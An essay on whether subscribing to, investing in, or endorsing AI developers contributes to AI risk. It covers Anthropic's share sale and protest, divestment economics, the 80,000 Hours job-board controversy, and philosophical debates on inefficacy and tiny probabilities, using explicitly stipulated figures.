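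On 18 November, the day Anthropic set the price, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, published a short statement of protest titled "MisAnthropic", which newspapers called a petition against the sale. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* lists the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow among the signatories, along with the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the co-founders of Hugging Face and xAI. They accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public while retreating from its commitments, in particular its earlier promise to pause development unilaterally if safeguards were inadequate. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) notes that the statement criticises the company's conduct and is not a technical test of its models.

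The statement urged people to reject what it called Anthropic's attempt to gain power in the name of the greater good. The passages that Mint and Exame report contain no call to refuse the shares. The appeal to investors came from the physicist and campaigner Max Tegmark, and Combs (2026) used it for the headline *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*. At the stock exchange the next day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe.

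If the protest reduced the money raised, it did so by too little to detect. The shares were priced above the range that Anthropic had first proposed and ended their first day 17 per cent higher. They dropped soon afterwards, but technology shares had been falling for a week before the sale, so the drop is weak evidence that the critics persuaded anyone. The protest also came too late to shrink the offering, because investors had placed their orders by the evening of 18 November. A campaign with that aim would have had to reach the large funds weeks earlier.

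### What selling or refusing shares does

Most people who own shares in a large developer bought them from another shareholder. Some who fear AI risk have sold their shares (divested), hoping to make it harder for the company to raise money. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), by the finance professors Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen, examines whether investors have this effect when they avoid companies they consider harmful.

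The study concerns a company's cost of capital, the yearly return that investors expect on their money. When that cost is higher, the company has fewer projects worth paying for. When ethical investors sell, other people have to hold the shares. Those people now own more of these shares than they would choose if they were spreading their risks, so they want a slightly higher return, and the price falls until they can expect it.

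Berk and van Binsbergen found that the rise in the cost of capital depends on three inputs: how much of investors' money is ethical, how much of the market those investors avoid, and how closely the avoided shares move with the rest. The standard model of share prices combines them as follows, if the avoided shares are about as volatile as the market:

rise in cost of capital = market premium × a × (1 − ρ²) × e ÷ (1 − e)

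The market premium is the extra yearly return that shares pay over safe bonds. *a* is the avoided companies' share of the whole market, *e* is the fraction of money that belongs to ethical investors, and ρ is the correlation between the avoided shares and the others. If the two always move together, ρ is 1 and the avoided shares are perfect substitutes for the rest. The remaining investors then buy them without requiring a higher return, so the rise is zero.

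Berk and van Binsbergen concluded that the ethical funds that existed when they wrote had too small an effect on companies' cost of capital to alter those companies' investment decisions. They also could not detect any effect on the cost of capital of companies whose ethical status had changed. They estimated that ethical investors would need more than 80 per cent of all investable wealth to move the cost of capital by one percentage point.

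AI shares give a similar answer. Suppose that AI developers make up 10 per cent of the market, that the premium is 5 percentage points, that the correlation is 0.8, and that investors with 2 per cent of the money sell all their AI shares. Then:

5 × 0.10 × 0.36 × 0.0204 = 0.0037 percentage points

A data centre that had to return 10 per cent a year to be worth building would now have to return 10.0037 per cent. AI shares are more volatile than the market. If their price swings are twice as large, the effect is four times as large, but an increase of 0.015 percentage points would still not stop a project. Investors with 85 per cent of all the money would have to sell to raise the cost of capital by a full percentage point under the original assumptions.

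The best reply is that real investors are much less flexible than those in the model. In the formula, the remaining investors buy whatever the ethical investors sell after a very small drop in price. Many large funds cannot do that, because their rules fix how much of each share they hold. The economists Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimated in 2021 that moving $1 into the stock market raises its total value by about $5. For a single company, where buyers can switch to similar shares, studies often find an effect nearer $1.

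The difference matters when a developer is selling new shares. In its public offering Anthropic sold new shares worth about 5.3 per cent of a company valued at $1.5 trillion. If buying $10,000 of existing shares adds $10,000 to the company's value, and the effect lasts until the company next sells 5.3 per cent of itself, Anthropic gains about $530. The standard model gives a figure nearer $50. (This assumes that the price is next year's payout divided by the gap between the cost of capital and the payout's growth rate, and that the gap is 2 percentage points.)

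The effect may also fade before the developer makes use of it. In an online discussion, *Ethical AI investments?*, one participant estimated the effect of selling $300,000 of Microsoft shares. He assumed that the sale would lower the share price by one cent for one month and very slightly raise Microsoft's borrowing costs. He estimated that this would cost Microsoft about $5,000, of which perhaps $500 would otherwise have gone to AI. He ignored the effect on new shares because Microsoft was buying back more than it issued, and a company that buys its own shares gains from a lower price. Another participant objected that an extra dollar might be more likely to go to AI than an average dollar. The inputs are guesses, as he said, but the point about buybacks is a good one. A developer that doesn't need to sell shares has little reason to care who owns them, except that a high share price helps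 it pay its staff and buy other companies.

| $10,000 spent on | Who receives it | Estimated gain to the company |
|---|---|---|
| A funding round that would otherwise fall short | The developer | $10,000, or more if it attracts others |
| Anthropic shares in the oversubscribed offering | Anthropic, with $240 to its founders | about $470 |
| Anthropic shares from another holder, before a new sale of similar size | The other holder | about $50 to $530 |
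| Microsoft shares from another holder | The other holder | about $170, of which $17 goes to AI |

The second and third rows are similar. A buyer in the offering pays Anthropic directly, but because many other investors are waiting to buy the same shares, she affects the company's funds mainly by raising demand, much as a buyer on the exchange does. The division between primary and secondary markets matters much more when a developer is struggling to find investors than when it is turning them away.

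### Index and pension funds

Many people own AI shares they didn't choose because they invest through index funds. An index fund buys every share on a published list, usually in proportion to each company's value, without judging what the companies do. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz expected Anthropic to join one such list, the Nasdaq 100, soon after trading began. Funds that copy the list must buy a company's shares when it joins, whatever the price, which makes them the kind of inflexible investor that Gabaix and Koijen describe.

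The amounts are small for one saver. If Anthropic made up 2 per cent of an index fund, $10,000 paid into the fund would buy $200 of Anthropic shares from other holders. By the estimates above, that would add between $1 and $11 to what the company raises in its next large share sale.

Savers also had a stake in Anthropic before the listing, through its larger shareholders. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) reports that Alphabet holds nearly 10 per cent of Anthropic and Amazon close to 11 per cent, worth about $149 billion and $159 billion at the offer price. Alphabet also owns Google, which develops AI itself. Both shareholders are among the largest companies in any broad index of American shares, so a person who avoids Anthropic but keeps an ordinary index fund still owns a little of it.

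Pension funds are exposed in the same two ways. Asianet Newsable's list of investors in Anthropic's September 2025 funding round includes one pension fund, the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, and the state investment funds of Singapore and Qatar. The list is incomplete, and most of the exposure is indirect, since any pension fund that holds a broad range of American shares owns part of Alphabet and Amazon. Senator Elizabeth Warren has raised retirement savings with Anthropic, but her concern is that savers could lose money if the listing goes badly.

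The direct investment deserves more attention than indirect investment. Ontario Teachers' bought new shares in a private round, so its members' savings went to Anthropic itself, in a year when strong demand led the company to raise more than twice what it had planned. The pension fund's managers could have declined to invest, but an index fund's managers can't make that choice about a single company, so a saver who wants to avoid developers has to move to a different fund.

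## What an endorsement changes

An endorser may give a developer no money, but her words matter because they can lead other people to buy the product, apply for a job, invest, or decide that the company needs less supervision. One person's subscription is worth $240 a year, while her praise can lead to hundreds of subscriptions or to none.

### Kinds of endorsement and whom they move

| Kind | What listeners may conclude | Who is most likely to act on it |
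|---|---|---|
| Recommending a product | It is useful and worth the price | Customers |
| Vouching for a developer's safety | The company handles dangerous systems carefully | Engineers, customers, investors, legislators |
| Advertising its jobs | Working there does some good | Recruits |
| Joining its board or advisers | Someone with inside knowledge is satisfied | Investors, regulators, journalists |
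| Staying silent | Someone who would have objected sees no problem | Anyone who expected an objection |

Praise for a product can affect AI risk without mentioning safety, because a reviewer who recommends a chatbot for its translations brings in the same revenue as one who recommends it for its caution. But vouching for a developer's safety also reaches people who would ignore a product review, such as an engineer who has so far refused to work on AI on moral grounds.

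Recruits may matter more than customers. A developer with as much cash as Anthropic could easily wait for another million dollars of revenue, but money alone does not produce good researchers. In its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours infers from the high salaries and fast hiring at AI developers that they are short of talent.

Investors look for reassurance from people who know a company well, which is partly why Jaan Tallinn hesitated before putting money into Anthropic. Legislators do too. If experts vouch for a company, a legislator with few technical staff may look at it less closely or consult it when drafting new rules. Consulting the company can help or harm. 80,000 Hours credits AI companies with an important part in the US executive order on safe AI, but notes that they have a conflict of interest when they shape rules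 for themselves and their competitors.

### How far endorsements move people

The effect depends on three numbers:

support moved = people reached × share who change their choice × value of each change

Suppose 50,000 people read the researcher's claim that one developer is the safest, and one in 500 buys a $240 annual subscription from it because of her claim. The company gains 100 subscribers and $24,000 a year, a hundred times what she could contribute by subscribing herself. If 70 of the 100 switched from a rival, $16,800 of that moved from other developers and $7,200 is new to the industry. Some of the new money may come from people who avoided AI until an expert reassured them. Praise for the most careful developer can therefore both shift business in a safer direction and enlarge the industry.

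A single recruit can outweigh all of this. A developer that pays an engineer $500,000 a year, about what 2,000 subscribers pay, presumably gets at least that much value from the engineer's work.

A company's accounts don't show these numbers. 80,000 Hours' *Work with us* gives some of the best figures an endorser has published. It reports that more than 10 million people have read the organisation's work and that more than 3,000 say they significantly changed their career plans as a result, or about three readers in 10,000. The true share is higher if most people who change plans never report it, and lower if some of the 3,000 would have changed theirs anyway. The total covers every kind of career, so it doesn't show how many people went to work for an AI developer.

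Endorsers also tend to praise companies that are already doing well, so growth after an endorsement is weak evidence that the endorsement caused it. Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random who hears the endorsement. In 2021 the economist Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues surveyed 9,650 Czech doctors and found that 90 per cent trusted the Covid vaccines. When 2,101 members of the public guessed this figure, the most common answer was 50 per cent. The researchers told a random half of this group the true figure and followed everyone for nine months. The vaccination rate was about four percentage points higher among those who had been told.

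Floyd Zhang tested a single endorser on a more divisive subject. The scientific journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Zhang showed some of 4,260 Americans a message about the endorsement and the rest an unrelated message about the journal. Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's view of Biden or Donald Trump. But Trump supporters who read about the endorsement trusted *Nature* less than those who read the other message, and requested 38 per cent fewer of its articles on vaccines when offered them.

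The Czech effect is probably larger than one AI researcher could achieve, because the doctors nearly all agreed and AI researchers do not, though switching chatbots takes less resolve than getting vaccinated. The *Nature* result shows that an endorser can lose trust without persuading anyone. That danger is smaller while AI is not a partisan issue. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a page published with its 2026 video on OpenAI, describes public opinion on AI as not yet split along clear party lines.

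### 80,000 Hours and the OpenAI listings

80,000 Hours runs a job board that includes vacancies at AI developers. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, forum user Raemon (2024) accused OpenAI of being manipulative and reckless and of failing to prioritize serious safety work. OpenAI had publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling very powerful AI. Several senior safety staff had resigned that spring, reportedly in part because the team never received it, and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Raemon accepted that some people might do good work at OpenAI, but thought that this took unusual skill and knowledge of the company, which a job board cannot give to strangers.

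Conor Barnes, who runs the job board, agreed with much of this. He replied that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would put existential safety first, but that the board did not endorse organisations. The board had already cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, a small part of what the company advertised. Critics answered that many readers would take a listing as approval of the company, whatever 80,000 Hours intended. One offered to reconsider if a survey found that fewer than a tenth of visitors drew that conclusion. Another argued that anyone who first learned of OpenAI's vacancies from a job board was unlikely to contribute much to safety there.

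80,000 Hours kept the listings and reworded its description of OpenAI, as Barnes recounts in *All of Conor Barnes's Comments + Replies*. The description first called OpenAI "a leading AI research and product company" and mentioned only that the company's safety work was in the news. By 5 July it also said that 80,000 Hours recommended specific positions there, not necessarily others. A month later, "frontier" had replaced "leading", a change Raemon had proposed because "frontier" confers less status, and the description had a link about the company's treatment of staff. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, welcomed the change but thought a friend considering a job at OpenAI most needed to know that the company had threatened to take back stock people had already earned.

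80,000 Hours still tells visitors to its job board that a listing endorses the role, not the organisation, and that they should treat it as "a positive signal". Barnes has explained that 80,000 Hours does not post jobs advancing AI capabilities at the leading developers, or any job it thinks does more harm than good.

Judging the job separately from the employer has some merit, but it is hard to do in practice. A security engineer who prevents the theft of a dangerous system may lower AI risk even at a careless company. Staff can also have influence. According to the page with the OpenAI video, employees' complaints about OpenAI's political activities led to clarifications and new commitments. But 80,000 Hours itself believes that the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies speed up the development of powerful AI, and it has heard of companies steering applicants for safety jobs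 towards other roles.

The board's presentation also encourages more trust than its vetting justifies. In August 2026, 80,000 Hours still introduced the jobs as "Handpicked to help you tackle the world's most pressing problems". Its staff normally spend less than a minute on each vacancy if they know the organisation and the type of role, though they spend longer on unfamiliar ones. A visitor who reads only the first line could reasonably assume that staff examine each job more closely.

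### Silence as approval

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg argues that in conversation we may assume that people who let a claim pass do not object to it. Donohue, in *Silence as Complicity and Action as Silence*, applies a similar idea to conduct in general, arguing that people owe one another reasonable care not to create or confirm false beliefs through their words, acts or omissions. In one of Donohue's examples, Benedict, a corporate director, knows that his company is doing serious wrong but does not tell his fellow directors, regulators or the press. Donohue holds him complicit because his position obliged him to object, even if objecting would have changed nothing.

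Even someone who doubts that conclusion can accept that Benedict's silence misleads people. Outsiders expect a director to protest or resign if something is badly wrong, so when he stays, they assume nothing is. They don't expect this of a subscriber. Donohue grants that nobody is responsible for every inference others draw, and that an act expresses a moral view less clearly where people disagree about the issue, as they do about eating meat. People also disagree about AI risk. A subscriber who never mentions it conveys almost nothing, but a safety adviser whom the developer names in its publicity conveys a good deal.

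People can also misread silence. Until May 2024 OpenAI used financial pressure to make departing employees sign agreements not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. Anyone who took their silence for contentment was mistaken, and OpenAI was more to blame for the mistake than the employees were.

Quiet withdrawals cause similar mistakes. Barnes took down the listings of Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, after reading news about it, without announcing the decision. When another user's comment seemed to imply that a silent majority still found Manifund acceptable, he replied that most organisations had probably done the same as him. Removing a listing stops new readers from relying on it but doesn't inform people who already have.

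### When endorsers answer for others' reliance

Adults make their own choices, so an endorser is not responsible for everything her listeners do. A comparable case in English law is *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), in which a bank vouched for a company's credit and an advertising agency that relied on the reference lost about £17,000 when the company failed. The House of Lords held that people with special skill can owe a duty of care to those who reasonably rely on their statements. The agency still lost the case, because the bank had given its opinion "without responsibility". A disclaimer has less moral force if the endorser knows that most of her audience will never see it.

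An endorser's expertise matters because it gives listeners a reason to stop checking for themselves. Listeners can tell that a film star who calls a chatbot safe knows no more than they do, but not whether an AI researcher has examined the developer's safety tests or is guessing. The researcher should therefore say which. Even an expert in building AI may not know how a particular company makes its decisions.

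Listeners can allow for an endorser's interests only if they know about them. In its guide to working at AI companies, 80,000 Hours recommends an article by Holden Karnofsky. A footnote discloses that he co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Readers who see the footnote can take these interests into account when judging the advice, though the disclosure does not show that the advice is either biased or sound. Other readers may miss it because it is not in the main text.

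An endorser also answers only for what she endorsed. Someone who praises a company's security team has not vouched for its sales department, if she made that limit clear.

Facts change, and an endorsement left in place keeps persuading people. Arden Koehler (2024), introducing a revised version of the guide under the same title, explained that events over the previous year had made 80,000 Hours more concerned about work at these companies, which was a proper response. In September 2026, however, the guide still described the leading developers "as of summer 2024" and still cited a ranking by the website AI Lab Watch that put Anthropic first for avoiding extreme risks, OpenAI second and Google DeepMind third. The break-in at Hugging Face and the dispute over Anthropic's promise to pause had both happened in between. The ranking may still be right, and the guide warns that it could date quickly,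 but that warning is a poor substitute for checking whether the ranking still holds.

### "Safer than its rivals" and "safe"

If one developer's systems have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and each rival's have a 4 per cent chance, the developer is safer than its rivals. It is still not safe by any ordinary standard, since nobody would board an aircraft with a 2 per cent chance of crashing.

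The comparison helps a customer who will buy a chatbot anyway choose which one. It is little help to an engineer deciding whether to join the industry or a legislator deciding whether to require inspections, because they need to know how large the danger is. Making the comparison also requires knowing about every rival, and developers keep many of their safety tests private. The comparison can also become false when a rival improves, even if the developer has changed nothing.

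The researcher called one developer the safest, which only compares it with the others, so she bears less responsibility than if she had called it safe. But journalists quote her, and she could have predicted that some would turn "safest" into "safe". She could have prevented most of the misunderstanding by saying which practices she had compared and when, whether she had any stake in the company, and that its systems might still be dangerous.

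An endorser who leaves out the qualifications her praise needs shares responsibility for the choices of the people she foreseeably misleads. If she includes them, a person who subscribes on her word is mainly responsible for his own choice. If the developer later abandons the practices she praised, she should withdraw her praise as publicly as she gave it.

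## Weighing a very small chance of a very large harm

The contributions traced so far are tiny next to what a developer needs. A subscriber could have closed one 52-millionth of OpenAI's revenue shortfall in November 2026, and the buyer of $10,000 in shares added about $470 to what Anthropic raised. Many people conclude that such amounts cannot matter morally, because one contribution changes nothing and so its effects cannot make it wrong. Philosophers call this argument the inefficacy objection.

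The inefficacy objection is most awkward for consequentialists, who judge acts only by their consequences. They want to say that people should not take part in collective practices that do great harm, yet each participant can reply that the harm would be just as great without her. But Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, points out that the objection matters to nearly everyone, because most other moral theories also count an act's effects among the reasons for or against it.

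### The expected-effect reply

The usual reply is that one contribution very probably changes nothing but has a small chance of changing a great deal. Derek Parfit reasoned this way about voting in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), as Peter Singer and Alastair Norcross did about eating chicken. Norcross supposed that the poultry industry responds only when another 10,000 people give up chicken, and that each of them had eaten 25 birds a year. A person who gives it up has a 1 in 10,000 chance of prompting the response, which spares 250,000 birds a year. The expected effect is 25 birds spared a year, the same as if the industry responded to each person who gave up chicken.

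*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) illustrates the reasoning with a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. If 67 customers buy one chicken each in a day, he orders two crates, and no single customer makes a difference because he would still have ordered two if any one of them had stayed away. If exactly 75 customers buy one, each of them makes a difference, because he would have ordered two crates instead of three if any one of them had stayed away. A customer doesn't know what the day's total will be. One total in 25 is a multiple of 25, so she has a 1 in 25 chance of adding 25 chickens to the order, and the expected effect of her purchase is one more chicken ordered.

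The reasoning also works for money. Suppose a developer takes one further step, such as building a larger system, each time its revenue rises by another $N, and each step does harm H. A contribution of $d, smaller than $N, triggers a step only if other people's payments have already brought the total to within $d of the next one. If the contributor has no idea where the total stands, that chance is d ÷ N. Multiplying it by the harm gives:

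expected effect = (d ÷ N) × H

Doubling both N and H doesn't change the result, so a contributor needs to know only the amount of harm per dollar, not how big the steps are.

Kagan distinguishes cases like the butcher's from those in which each act makes a difference too small for anyone to notice. In his example, 1,000 people each control a switch that adds a little current to a torture machine, and the victim can't feel the difference any single switch makes. Kagan denies that such cases are possible, since a victim who goes from no pain to agony must notice a change at some point. Most of this dispute doesn't arise for AI risk, because a person either dies in a catastrophe or does not. A small contribution adds a small chance of death, so nobody has to decide whether an imperceptible pain counts.

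### Worked figures for the subscriber

Every figure in this example is stipulated to make the arithmetic easy. Suppose each $1 billion that a developer receives leads to one more step, and each step adds a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people. One step then causes 8,000 expected deaths. The subscriber's $240 has a 1 in 4.2 million chance of triggering a step, so its expected effect is:

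(240 ÷ 1,000,000,000) × 8,000 = 0.0019 deaths

That is the same as a 1 in 520 chance of killing one person. Expressing this harm in money makes it easier to compare with what the subscriber gains. The US Department of Transportation values one prevented death at about $13 million when it decides whether a safety measure justifies its cost. At that rate, the expected harm is worth about $25,000, a hundred times the price of the subscription, and few people get that much value from a chatbot.

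The same formula gives 0.0038 expected deaths for the buyer who added $470, 0.058 for the researcher whose praise brought $7,200 of new money into the industry, and 240 for an early grant of $30 million. The grant figure is the least reliable because the formula applies a mature industry's price per step to a time when systems were much cheaper and weaker.

The assumed chance of one in a million per $1 billion adds up to a 1 per cent chance of extinction if developers take in $10 trillion before the danger passes. Someone who agrees with Evan Hubinger that the chance is above 10 per cent would have to multiply the results by at least ten. A sceptic who puts the total chance at one in a million would divide them by 10,000, which would make the harm from a year's subscription worth about $2.50.

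### Slack between the payment and the harm

Budolfson objects that the formula treats contributors as knowing nothing about how close the total is to the next threshold, when they often know it is far away. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and sells the rest cheaply to a neighbour as fuel. Richard would print 25,000 the next month only if he sold more than 18,000. The formula implies that each purchase causes about one extra shirt to be printed. But sales have never come near 18,000, so the true expected effect of a purchase is almost zero.

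Budolfson argues that real supply chains have similar slack. Unsold meat goes into dog food, for instance, and ranchers tend to raise as many cattle as they can afford, regardless of small price changes. If slack makes the subscriber 100 times less likely to trigger a step, and the step does no more harm than before, her 0.0019 expected deaths fall to 0.000019. That is equivalent to about $250 of harm, and a person who finds a chatbot very useful could reasonably think the benefit is greater.

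In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden replies that slack moves the thresholds further apart without removing them. A person is then less likely to cross one, but crossing it usually has a larger effect. He also accuses Budolfson of looking only at the short run. Ranchers may keep the same number of cattle this year whatever they earn, but lower profits leave them less to invest next year and lead some of them to leave the business. Hedden argues that the expected effect would vanish only if a contributor had detailed knowledge of both the thresholds and everyone else's behaviour. Budolfson's example stipulates that Richard's customers have that knowledge.

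Figures from the poultry industry support Hedden. *Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell 2022) cites an estimate that if Americans bought a million more chickens, farmers would raise about 760,000 more. The purchases could not have that total effect if each had almost none. Isaacs and colleagues also imagine a consumer who knows the market well enough to be 95 per cent sure that Americans will eat between 9.58 and 9.62 billion chickens in a year. Even then, one purchase increases the expected number of chickens raised by at least 0.68.

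They also explain why waste alone does little to reduce the expected effect of one purchase. A shop that always orders 1,000 more chickens than it expects to sell still orders one fewer when it expects to sell one fewer. If nine in ten messages from shops to farms get lost, the effect of a million purchases shrinks by the same proportion as the effect of one. So anyone who claims that slack absorbs nearly all of one person's effect must also show either that the market barely responds to a million people or that this person knows where the thresholds are.

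The case for a hundredfold reduction looks weak for AI on both counts. If OpenAI's managers can misjudge its yearly revenue by $12.5 billion, a subscriber cannot know where revenue stands between two steps $1 billion apart. And if slack reduced the effect by a factor of 100 on average, a developer that lost $100 billion in revenue would give up one step instead of 100, yet much smaller shortfalls were enough to worry OpenAI's finance chief.

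Unlike Richard's spare T-shirts, which Budolfson stipulates fall apart after a month, a developer's cash reserve lasts. A payment that changes nothing in a year of plentiful capital is still in the developer's account the next year, unless the company has returned it to shareholders. If a developer with eager investors responds to the payment by selling fewer shares, the effect might be several times smaller. The developers' published finances don't provide the evidence needed to show that it is 100 times smaller.

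Budolfson makes a different argument about climate change, which Nefsky sets out in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*. If one car trip pushes total emissions past a threshold, other people's emissions would have done so an instant later. Similarly, OpenAI takes in $240 about every 0.15 seconds, so a subscription may only bring its next system forward by that long. Nefsky thinks such a tiny change in timing is as likely to lessen the damage from climate change as to worsen it. But with AI there is reason to think earlier is worse, because researchers have less time to make the system safe. If a year's delay at OpenAI lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million, bringing the system forward by 0.15 seconds would cause 0.00004 expected deaths, a harm valued at about $500, which is smaller than in the original example but not zero.

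Occasionally a contributor knows that she is far from any threshold. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* gives the example of a voter in New Jersey whose preferred candidate is certain to get between 56 and 64 per cent of the state's vote. Her vote has practically no chance of being pivotal. The paper suggests that she may still have a reason to vote, because people who think alike tend to act alike, so her decision is evidence of theirs. On this view, a subscriber who cancels has reason to expect that others with the same worries are cancelling too. Critics reply that she doesn't cause them to cancel, so the good they do is not an effect of her choice. This dispute between evidential and causal decision theory has gone on for decades without being settled, and it would be risky to make blame for a subscription depend on it.

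In any case, slack would not show that consequentialists give bad advice. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), argues that the strongest reasons for one person not to bother apply equally to a group. If a developer could absorb 10,000 cancellations without changing its plans, those 10,000 people would achieve nothing even together. There would then be no collective harm that consequentialism had failed to hold them responsible for.

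### Doubt about the direction

Slack can only shrink the expected effect, whereas doubt about its direction can turn a harm into a benefit. Suppose the subscriber thinks there is a 55 per cent chance that her money has the harmful effect described above and a 45 per cent chance that it is equally helpful, perhaps because it supports a careful developer against a careless one. The expected effect is then:

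0.0019 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.00019 deaths

| Assumptions about the $240 | Expected deaths | Value at $13 million a death |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly harmful, no slack | 0.0019 | $25,000 |
| 55% harmful and 45% helpful, no slack | 0.00019 | $2,500 |
| Certainly harmful, trigger 100 times less likely | 0.000019 | $250 |
| 55% harmful and 45% helpful, trigger 100 times less likely | 0.0000019 | $25 |

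If the subscription is equally likely to harm or help, its expected effect is zero. If it is 45 per cent likely to harm and 55 per cent likely to help, it prevents as many expected deaths as it would cause with those odds reversed. Few people could explain why they put the chance of harm at 55 per cent and not 45, so many honest estimates will range from net harm to net benefit.

A more general version of this worry is that nobody can foresee most of what an act will lead to. A chance delay at a crossing may decide who is born a century later. *The Cluelessness Objection*, a chapter on a website about utilitarianism, recommends judging acts by their expected effects instead of their actual ones. Consequences that nobody can foresee are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out and the foreseeable ones decide the matter. This is a good answer for the delay at the crossing, but it helps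 less with AI because people can already name effects on each side. Money speeds up development, and it may also strengthen a careful company. The philosopher Hilary Greaves calls this harder situation "complex cluelessness". The reasons on each side do not cancel out merely because they are hard to compare. A person has more reason to investigate before making a large grant than before paying $20, because more depends on the answer.

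Someone might also object that preventing deaths doesn't make up for causing them, as a surgeon may not kill one patient to save another. That objection has less force here, because the same 8 billion people face both the risk the payment adds and the risk it removes, and nobody is sacrificed for anyone else. (Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity have examined a related question about carbon emissions, whether a person may create a risk and then pay to cancel it.)

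### Nefsky's dilemma for the expected-effect reply

Nefsky argues that the reply leads to the wrong verdicts whichever numbers are correct. She compares Ms Lavish, who goes for a drive in a large car nearly every Sunday and often flies on holiday, with Ms Green, who lives very frugally and occasionally drives to the woods for a hike. One of Green's drives can produce the same emissions and pleasure as one of Lavish's, in which case the two drives have the same expected effect. If the expected harm is large enough to make Lavish's drive wrong, Green's is wrong too, which Nefsky finds far too strict. Otherwise, all of Lavish's drives are permissible, which she finds far too lenient.

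The same dilemma applies to chatbots. Compare a person who pays $20 for a single month to translate some letters with one who keeps five subscriptions all year. A $20 payment does about $2,100 worth of expected harm on the first line of the table, so both people act wrongly. It does about $2 worth on the last line, so both may keep paying. One could be wrong to pay and the other not only if they differed in what they gain.

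Nefsky suggests that people have a duty not to do such things too much, which she calls an imperfect obligation. Green keeps within the limit and Lavish does not, even if none of Lavish's drives is wrong on its own. This fits how many people think about their own consumption, but the limit still has to be set. And if a payment really did $2,100 worth of harm for a few translated letters, it is hard to believe that it would be innocent merely because it was rare. Nefsky's idea is most attractive where each payment does about as much good as harm, or where nobody can tell which is greater.

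Nefsky (2023) argues in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* that a person needs some reason to think her act could help bring about the outcome, and that taking part in a group effort is not enough. She thinks an act may help even if it doesn't determine whether the outcome occurs. This possibility matters most when someone else would have paid anyway.

### Whether very small probabilities may be ignored

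On the assumed figures, the subscriber has a 1 in 4.2 million chance of triggering a step, and that step has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. The chance that her $240 ends humanity is therefore about 1 in 4 trillion. Many people would say that a sensible person ignores a chance this small.

In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed treating any probability below 1 in 10,000 as zero. He had calculated that a healthy man of 56 had about this chance of dying within the next day, and such a man does not worry about it. A cut-off also protects people from absurd demands. In a story told by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks for a man's wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. However unlikely this is, the mugger can raise the promised reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value, unless the man ignores very small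 probabilities.

Hedden, by contrast, holds that no chance is too small to count, since what matters is the chance multiplied by the size of the effect. Intuition is a poor guide to whether a chance is small enough to neglect. Isaacs and colleagues cite psychologists who found that people judging expected effects by feel often round small probabilities down to zero. Isaacs and colleagues agree that a single chicken purchase almost certainly changes nothing, but "almost certainly" could mean a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 1 billion chance of an effect, and people can't tell these apart by intuition.

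The strongest argument against a cut-off is that small risks add up. If 833 million people each pay $240, developers receive $200 billion. On the stipulated figures, that pays for 200 steps, adds a 1 in 5,000 chance of extinction and causes 1.6 million expected deaths. If each person ignored their own 1 in 4 trillion chance, together they would ignore a risk large enough to count even under Buffon's rule. A developer's managers could use the same excuse to approve one $1 billion step after another without ever considering the danger, because each step carries a one-in-a-million chance, well below Buffon's limit.

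Parfit made this point with nuclear reactors. Suppose each component has a one-in-a-million chance of failing disastrously on any given day, and engineers ignore chances that small. With enough components and reactors, a disaster will soon follow.

A defender of cut-offs can sensibly reply that people should apply the cut-off to the total risk from everyone who does the same thing, not to one person's share. This still lets people dismiss the mugger, because a million muggers making the same promise would be no more believable than one. But it removes the subscriber's excuse, since her chance is so small partly because she is one of very many people paying. A sceptic may still dismiss extinction by AI if she thinks the whole idea is as far-fetched as the mugger's story, but she would then have to say the same about the developer's own spending.

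### Raising a risk when no harm follows

Almost every subscriber will turn out to have caused no harm, but people may still have grounds to complain. A drunk driver who gets home safely still did wrong, although philosophers disagree about why.

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek offers an explanation in *Imposing Risk* (2017). He compares putting someone at risk with setting a trap on a path she might take. Even if she never walks there, she has lost a safe route, and so has less freedom to choose how to live. Critics question what she has lost if she would never have gone that way. The comparison suits extinction in one respect, because nobody can move away from an AI catastrophe as they could from traffic. It suits a single subscription less well, since a 1 in 4 trillion chance barely reduces anyone's options. On Oberdiek's account, the developer is a far more plausible wrongdoer than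 any one customer, because its decisions affect the risk much more.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the idea that people have a right not to be put at risk by others. Taken strictly, this right would forbid driving, so in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013) he allows people to expose someone to a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but nearly everybody benefits from being able to travel and from the lorries that deliver food. AI does less well by this standard. At least 700 million people, about 9 per cent of the world's population, use leading systems every week. Many of the others may eventually gain from new medicines or cheaper goods, but for now they face the same danger as users and get less of the benefit.

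Hansson's condition applies to the whole system, not to each payment, so a subscriber might do nothing wrong if governments made developers limit the danger and spread the benefits widely. If governments do not do this, she is taking part in an unfair exchange, though she has little power to change its terms.

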